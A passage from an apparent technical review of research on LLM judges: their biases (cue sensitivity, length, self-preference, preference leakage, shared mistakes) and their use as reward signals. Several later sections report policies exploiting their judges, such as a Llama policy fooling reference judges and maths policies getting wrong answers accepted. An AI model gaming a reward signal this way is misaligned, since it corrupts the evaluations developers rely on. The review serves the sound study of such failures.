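In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without cues such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Negative cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges. Positive cues raised it by at most 0.24. A filter could discard good examples because of a stray label or an old rating, so developers should remove such metadata before judging.

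In three open models, Xu and colleagues subtracted the activations for an original answer from those for the same answer with a cue. The differences for the same kind of cue pointed in similar directions. When they added that direction to the judge's activations for an original answer, the score fell as if the cue were there. When they subtracted it from the activations for an answer with the cue, the score returned close to normal. A random change of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect, so the direction influences the score and is not just a by-product of it.

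The same directions helped predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, the predictor assigned a higher risk to an affected answer than to an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A developer could use the predictor to flag suspect scores for review, but only if the judge's internal activations are accessible.

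### Remedies and their measured effect

Soumik compared several remedies on two sets of pairs. One contains ordinary chatbot answers, which people sometimes rated as tied. In the other, one response is clearly better and the worse one has superficial appeal. These are the averages for five judges, as the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels:

| Method | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
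|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Both orders | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Rubric with five criteria | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| Both orders, rubric and reasoning | 68.2 | 70.9 |

Reasoning first is the safest choice, since it helped on both sets and needs only one call to the judge. These results are averages, and individual judges differed widely. On the ordinary pairs, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% but made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

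Judging in both orders appears to reduce accuracy on the misleading pairs partly because Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted, and a tie is always wrong in a set without ties. A developer building preference data can drop those pairs instead. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 80 of 100 pairs and is right on 72 of those 80. Its benchmark accuracy would be 72%, but 90% of the labels the developer keeps would be correct.

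Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and had them analyse each summary before comparing. Together, these changes reduced contradictions between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, so a developer who kept only those pairs would lose most of the data. Adding only the tie option to a plain prompt increased contradictions in six of eight settings.

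Controlling length works best before judging. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the time at first, but 57% after Zarei and colleagues had the models revise each summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Developers can do this only when they generate the responses themselves. With existing data, they could instead rank examples against others of similar length.

A warning in the prompt can also help. When Yin and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.6 about authority cues, its accuracy on the citation pairs rose from 79% to 91%. Asking it to criticise its own verdict afterwards raised accuracy to only 84%, as it often labelled a citation as fabricated but still called its verdict unbiased. The warning has to name the bias, so it can only help with biases the developer has thought of.

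Training can reduce bias further. Zhou and colleagues generated bad responses with appealing surface features and trained judges to reject them. The bias sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without those responses lowered it to 20.7%. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 9.3% instead of 31.2%.

That reward model may have overcorrected, though. It chose correctly in 77.2% of the original pairs but 83.7% of the altered ones, so it did better when the wrong response had the appealing feature. The training responses with added features were always bad ones, which could teach a model that citations and headings are signs of a bad answer. The benchmark has the same design, so it can't detect this. A developer should also test such a judge on good responses with these features, or the judge might remove well-sourced examples from the data.

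### When surface features do signal quality

Some surface features are useful evidence of quality. A longer answer may be more complete, headings can make it easier to read, and citations let the reader check it. In the 169 pairs that Hou and colleagues studied, people strongly favoured longer answers, more so than any of the four judges did, so a judge that ignored length would probably have agreed with people less.

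A judge is biased when it gives a feature more weight than it deserves. Soumik tested this for length by padding some answers without adding new facts and cutting others short. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one in at least 88% of pairs, so they could recognise completeness. But Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred padded answers to unpadded ones, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the unpadded ones.

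Some judges favour formatting and length more than people do. When the content was identical, two annotators preferred the version with headings and lists in 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges did so in 73% to 97%. The sample is small, but the gap is large for most of those judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while Phi-4-mini's was 2 points weaker. A developer can make the same comparison on a labelled sample before deciding whether a judge needs correcting.

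Tests for these biases can also change more than surface features. To test for a confidence bias, Yin and colleagues made the correct answers sound uncertain. This changed what the answers claimed, so a judge that marks them down for unnecessary doubt is partly justified.

Errors in spelling and punctuation can lead a judge to find social bias in a response it would otherwise call neutral. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on responses to questions that invited a stereotype about one of two people. Each judge decided whether the response pointed to either person. After Ryu and colleagues added typos to about 30% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 from biased to neutral. GPT-5.4 changed 30 to biased and 24 to neutral, a difference too small to show a bias in either direction.

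The typos were artificial, and nobody checked whether every altered response kept its meaning. Still, a developer who used the Llama judge to remove socially biased text would probably also remove some neutral text just because it contained typos.

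## Judges related to the models that write the data

Developers often use the same model to write training examples and to decide which ones to keep. This can lead to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate text from itself or a related model higher than the text deserves. A judge can also pick its own response without bias, because a strong model may have written the better one. If a judge picks its own response in 70% of comparisons and careful experts would pick it in 65%, only the extra five percentage points are self-preference.

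### Self-preference between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from differences in answer quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders. They counted a model as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both times.

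Even an unbiased judge would score below 50% on this count, because some verdicts change with the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline to correct for this: how often the same judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

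Greater capability did not reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. LongCat picked the better answer most often, in 87% of pairs, yet it had the strongest self-preference. Of the thirteen models that were right at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and only three had a bias of 8 points or less.

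These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly identifying which answers are equally good. When three experts grouped answers by quality, their groupings matched the automatic ones on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Because the designated answer can be either of the two, the baseline accounts for inconsistent verdicts but not for a preference for a certain style. A judge that favors lists and also writes them will still appear to prefer its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used other models' verdicts as its reference, also found that response style affects self-preference. The cause matters little to a developer selecting data, since the judge keeps too much text that resembles its own either way.

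Yang and colleagues asked the four models that favoured themselves most to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced their bias by an average of 31.5%, but much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been only about 10% to 19%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias.

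### Preference leakage

A developer can stop a judge from rating its own text, but the judge may still rate text from a model that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Preference Leakage*. In their setup, a generator model writes training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge model rates the student's responses. The judge and the generator can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT.

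Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from pretrained versions to avoid habits learned from other models' instruction data. The trained models then answered questions from the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged which model had answered better.

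The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students. These are the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

For each student, the score measures how far the related judge's figure lies above the two judges' average, as a share of that average:

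GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 ≈ 19.9%

Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 ≈ 16.9%

The leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. If a developer used these verdicts to label preference pairs, switching from one judge to the other would change at least 18% of the labels.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
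|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Judges can be biased and still score near zero. GPT-4o and Llama may like the same kinds of answers, so each would favour the other's student as much as its own. In that case, using a judge from a different company might not help. The score also can't show which judge is more biased. When Li and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of three human annotators on 100 questions, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

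They then varied the relation between judge and generator, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and generator are the same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
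| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

In the two cases of descent, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for another Mistral model, so the judge's preferences persisted through two rounds of training on another model's output. The differences among the top three rows are too small to interpret, because rewording the judges' prompt raised one of the same-model scores from 28.7% to 38.7%. Older versions may score low because they are more distant from the generator or because they are noisier judges.

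Leakage increased steadily with the share of a student's data that came from the related generator, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. When the generators only chose between existing responses, students trained on those preferences by direct preference optimisation had an average leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the generators' own answers. This comparison used a single pair of generators, but it suggests that a model passes on its preferences more strongly by writing the data than by selecting it.

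The experiments measured how judges grade student models after training, not how they filter data, but the same mechanism creates a risk for filtering. If several models write responses and one of them is also the judge, it will probably keep too many of its own responses, and a model trained on the filtered data will adopt its style. A developer who then tests that model with the same judge will see a high score and may never notice the problem.

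### Favouring text without recognising its author

Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' responses. The judges were right only 30% to 53% of the time, which is roughly chance or worse. However, a small classifier trained on the responses could tell which of three students had written one with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The generators had evidently left clear traces in their students' writing.

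A judge can favour a model's answers without recognising which model wrote them. Suppose training has led a model both to open its answers with a short summary and to rate answers that do so more highly. A student model that imitates 30,000 of its answers will pick up the habit. When the first model later judges the student, it rewards these summaries as it would in any model's answers, but the student benefits more because it writes them more often.

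To test this explanation, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove distinctive features while keeping the meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, 9.8% when formatting was removed, and 11.2% when wording was removed. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the largest reduction was smaller, from 18.8% to 14.5%. Surface features therefore explain part of the leakage, and the rest may come from content or from traces that survived the rewriting. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions, where a definite answer means the judgment depends less on taste, and higher on writing and programming.

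Simple remedies did little to reduce the bias. On pairs with human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's response than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before judging. It fell to 7.3 when they estimated the bias on similar held-out examples and corrected the verdicts for it.

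### Shared mistakes

Relatedness can also affect judgements of correctness, because a judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the measure uses kappa's formula but calculates the expected agreement from the two models' accuracy.

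If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they instead give the same answer to 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

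Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the judges tended to be more similar to accurate models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

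More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. The measure assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so one especially tempting option could make models look more similar than they are. Errors in the benchmark's answer key would have the same effect, mostly among the best models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the overlap may be different now.

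The same study examined training on another model's labels. Across 15 tasks, four small models, each trained on a specific task, labelled examples for three larger ones. The larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy before this training and 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for the small models. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the labeller's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This makes sense because labels that repeat a model's own mistakes can't correct them. But these are correlations. A causal test would require making a model less similar without changing its abilities, which Goel and colleagues could not do.

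### Panels of judges

Shared mistakes limit what a developer gains from combining several judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of examples, and a majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel is therefore wrong on 10.4% of examples, about half as many as one judge. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong on 20%, the same as one judge, so the extra judges add cost without reducing errors.

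A stricter rule keeps an example only if every judge accepts it. The table compares the two rules when each judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad examples and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. In the middle row, all three judges are wrong together on 10% of examples, and their other mistakes are independent:

| Mistakes | Majority is wrong | Bad examples that pass unanimously | Good examples that pass unanimously |
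|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| Half shared | 13.1% | 10.1% | 63.2% |
| All shared | 20.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Requiring all the judges to approve an example lets through under 1% of bad examples if the judges' mistakes are independent, but 10% if they share half their mistakes. The rule also always rejects some good examples. A developer who sees many rejections can't tell from the number alone whether the panel is removing errors or just difficult examples.

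In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a unanimous panel to filter data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 4 Scout wrote sentences to fit a given label, and the researchers kept only those that the model they were training labelled differently. This finds difficult examples, but it also concentrates bad labels, because a good model will disagree with most of them. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the model judged 88% of examples correctly, nearly half of the examples kept would be mislabelled.

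They then kept only examples for which every judge gave the intended label:

| Judges | Examples kept | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B | 9,312 | 91.49% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Phi-4 | 6,438 | 92.13% |

Accuracy rose even though the number of examples fell by 60%, which suggests that the panel removed harmful ones. But Kazoom and colleagues did not compare these sets with random subsets of the same size, so the smaller number may itself have changed the result. They also added the judges in only one order, so Phi-4 alone might have done as well as all three together. No human checked whether the rejected examples were mislabelled.

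Other results in the same study make the benefit of one or two judges doubtful. Versions of the method with no judges reached 91.55% and 91.68%, depending on how they chose examples for the generator's prompt. Both are higher than the result with two judges, although the settings may not be identical. With three much smaller judges, which again all had to agree, the result was only 90.96%. The evidence favours the full panel of larger models over no filter, but it doesn't show that each extra judge helps.

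### What agreement between two models can validate

Developers sometimes check a judge with a second model. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a dataset for training agents to give their helpers only the tools and files those helpers need. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, carried them out and judged the resulting trajectories, the records of everything an agent did. It kept 2,871 of the 4,413 trajectories. GPT-6 Sol then judged a random sample of 100 by the same criteria and agreed with 91% of GLM's overall verdicts.

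This is good evidence that the filter doesn't depend much on which of the two models runs it. If both accepted about 65% of trajectories, chance alone would produce 54.5% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.80. GLM also rejected about a third of its own trajectories, so it did not approve everything it wrote.

But some of the agreement may come from shared errors, as it may for Tiwari's two judges, which agreed more with each other than with people. For example, both models might accept a report that looks complete but contains a wrong number.

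To find out how many faulty trajectories GLM kept and how many sound ones it rejected, people would have to open the files and test the results themselves. Reading only the agent's account could lead them to the same mistakes. If they found no faults in 100 randomly chosen trajectories that had passed, the true share of faulty trajectories among those that passed would probably be below 3%. They should also check a sample of rejected trajectories, because a filter can look accurate while it discards unusual but correct solutions.

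The training results are better evidence for this filter than the 91% agreement. Before this training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed 45.0% of tasks on a benchmark for managing helper agents. It completed 49.2% after training on unfiltered trajectories and 56.6% after training on filtered ones. Its precision in granting file access rose from 35.4% to 59.5% with the filter, but fell to 30.5% without it. GLM's verdicts were evidently useful, although their accuracy is unknown.

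### Models that grade their own training data

The judge and the writer are most closely related when one model writes and grades the data for its own training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made this approach well known. In that paper, a model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and its developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one as preference data. After training on those pairs, the model wrote and scored responses for the next round.

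When a model compares only its own responses with each other, any self-preference that raises all their scores equally cancels out. Its preferences among its own habits still affect the ranking, as do mistakes it makes both as a writer and as a judge. If the model believes a false date, for example, it may mark down the one response that gives the right date, and training will then make that response less likely.

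*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a later paper also from 2024, tried to improve the judge as well as the writer by having the model compare its own judgements and train on the better ones. This can make the judging more careful, but it adds no outside information about which judgements are correct. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that a related practice, having a model repeatedly revise its own answers, amplified the model's bias towards them.

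## A judge as the reward signal in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the policy, which then writes the next batch of responses. The judge is therefore scoring text that its earlier scores have shaped, whereas a judge used as a filter scores a fixed set of examples.

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge overrates. A filter that keeps the top tenth of responses can raise that share to at most one in 100. If each training update instead multiplies the odds of the flaw by 1.05, the flaw will appear in about 12% of responses after 100 updates and 95% after 200.

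### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a policy against a reward model goes wrong. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained and tested smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

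They related the large model's score to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure of distance, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when two models give every response the same probability. The formula is simplest for best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest:

R = d × (α − βd)

Here R is the gain in the large model's score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.81 when n is 10,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets.

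Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. A penalty on KL divergence did not raise the score attainable at a given divergence, and it worked much like stopping training early.

Independent, normally distributed noise would slow the rise in the large model's score but could not make it fall. A more likely cause of the fall is that the policy's responses stop resembling those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by reweighting the existing labels to match the policy's current responses, and reports better policies without new labels.

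### Judges with and without written reasoning

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale University, tested whether this makes judges better reward signals. They also count reward models as judges, but all the judges they trained are language models that state a score or a preference.

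Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

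Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy wrote eight responses per prompt. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that gave a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 returned 7.4. This produces fewer ties than whole-number scores. During training, each policy's own judge and the reference scored the policy's responses to held-out prompts.

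Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The policies' scores from the reference fell whatever the judge's size, though with larger judges they generally peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges received high scores from both their own judge and the reference. Their scores from the reference rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's responses and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of writing better answers. The reference's instructions already told it to look for such attempts, and rewriting those instructions several times did not help.

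The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 judges a model's responses against those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won about 90% of these comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The two Qwen policies did less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

### Static agreement and training results

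Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference on 738 examples. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, together with what happened to the policies by the reference's scores:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
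| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Scored high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Scored high |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Scored lower on average than with full effort |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Overoptimised more than with medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Overoptimised |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies trained with the larger judge received much lower scores from the reference. The agreement test used responses that other models had already written, so it could not show how a judge would score responses from a policy that had adapted to that judge.

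The reference wrote a rubric, a list of criteria, for each prompt. These rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement above every other judge's in the table, but the policies trained against it still overoptimised. More reasoning did help. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort one 200 and the full-effort one 982.

Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judgements, with each response's reward depending on how many of the other seven it beat. Judges with reasoning matched the reference's choices 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for judges without it. The policies trained on these judges differed as before. The Llama policy trained on the reasoning judge came close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of Arena-Hard-V2, again by exploiting the judge. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with pointwise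 scores.

### When the reference is also a model

All of these results measure quality by the reference's scores, although the exploit shows that those scores can be badly wrong. The reasoning judges trained high-scoring policies only if they had first imitated the reference's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning is essential. But imitation may also have given the judges the reference's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit a judge could also exploit the reference. Without human ratings, the study can't show which kind of judge trained the more useful policy.

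Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges that chose between two responses. Their reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

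Raychev and colleagues also compared versions of one reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

In both studies, the judges that did better worked in the same way as the reference. Liu and colleagues' reference reasons before scoring, while Raychev and colleagues' gives only a verdict. The two studies also trained their judges differently, so this may be a coincidence, but Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result. When they had another model compare the policies' stories, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the verdict-only judge opened with the same line, even though the reference rated them highly.

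### Tests with known answers

Mathematics problems allow a check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school-level problems. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. These are some of the results on held-out problems after 150 steps:

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
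|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Wang then replaced the judge with the true answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge was the reason it had not improved earlier. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the true answers.

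Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy. A judge's initial accuracy can therefore help predict how much it will be fooled, at least when a developer measures that accuracy on the policy's own responses. Even with the best judge, about half of the policy's wrong answers passed late in training.

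To predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use two rates:

rewarded flaws per step = responses per step × share with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of them and gets past the judge 95% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy has more chances to learn the first flaw, even though the judge is better at catching it.

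In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, the first flaw to take hold was the one predicted to earn the most rewards. The flaw that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of these runs. Using the judge's overall accuracy to predict which flaws a policy would exploit was worse than guessing. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one.

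Exploitation of the judge occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response's reward is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If it accepts six, each of their rewards is only 0.5 above. On a hard problem, a flawed response may be the only one the judge accepts, so training reinforces it very strongly.

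Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the policy's earlier training data because the flaws were otherwise too rare to take hold in runs of this length. A developer can use the same calculation before training, but only for flaws already on a list, and it predicts only the first flaw a policy will exploit. It would probably miss a strategy that the policy develops late in training, as happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

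### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward breaks the judge's decision into separate criteria for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and third, its reward is 7/10 = 0.7.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's verdicts. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three models rejected.

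On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

Better judging could not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three checking models used the rubrics, they preferred the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A preference for long answers can't explain why they favored the original without the rubrics, since the trained policy's answers were longer.

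About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether a response contained something, and less than 9% to whether it was correct or avoided unwanted content. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test rubrics with a different balance, so they have not shown that this imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each training setup only once.

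### Changing the reward during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of the criteria at every step. All responses to the same prompt still face the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, scored the policy on separate test questions every 20 steps. These are its scores for Qwen3 8B:

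| Test questions | Criteria left out | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which randomises the rubric, reduced the decline but did not stop it, and it barely changed the peak. In these runs, stopping at the peak would have helped more. A developer who used the regular checks to do this would have kept a science score of 67.5 without dropout, well above the later average with dropout.

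Fixed rubrics can also stop being useful even when the policy doesn't exploit them. Once every response meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects which responses training favours. *RARE* (2026) revises its rubrics during training to avoid this. In three comparisons, training continued from the same saved policy with either the old or the revised rubric, and the revised one gave better results over the next 20 steps.

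In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a rubric writer alongside the policy, with new rubrics at every step. The writer's reward is higher when its criteria separate the policy's responses and when they stay close to rubrics prepared in advance, which is meant to keep them from becoming arbitrary. This did better than fixed rubrics, but the same DeepSeek model judged the responses in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could come from adapting to that judge.

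A developer can also update the judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes periodic RLHF, which collects preferences on the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model on all the labels so far. More frequent updates improve the result but require more training runs. Even a reward model trained on carefully curated pairs may need such updates, because those pairs can't include responses the policy hasn't learned yet. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that updating alone isn't enough, because the policy and the judge may settle on a new exploit that is harder to detect.

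Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those responses drops when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three checking models' score. The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because the method treats the rubric as the goal.

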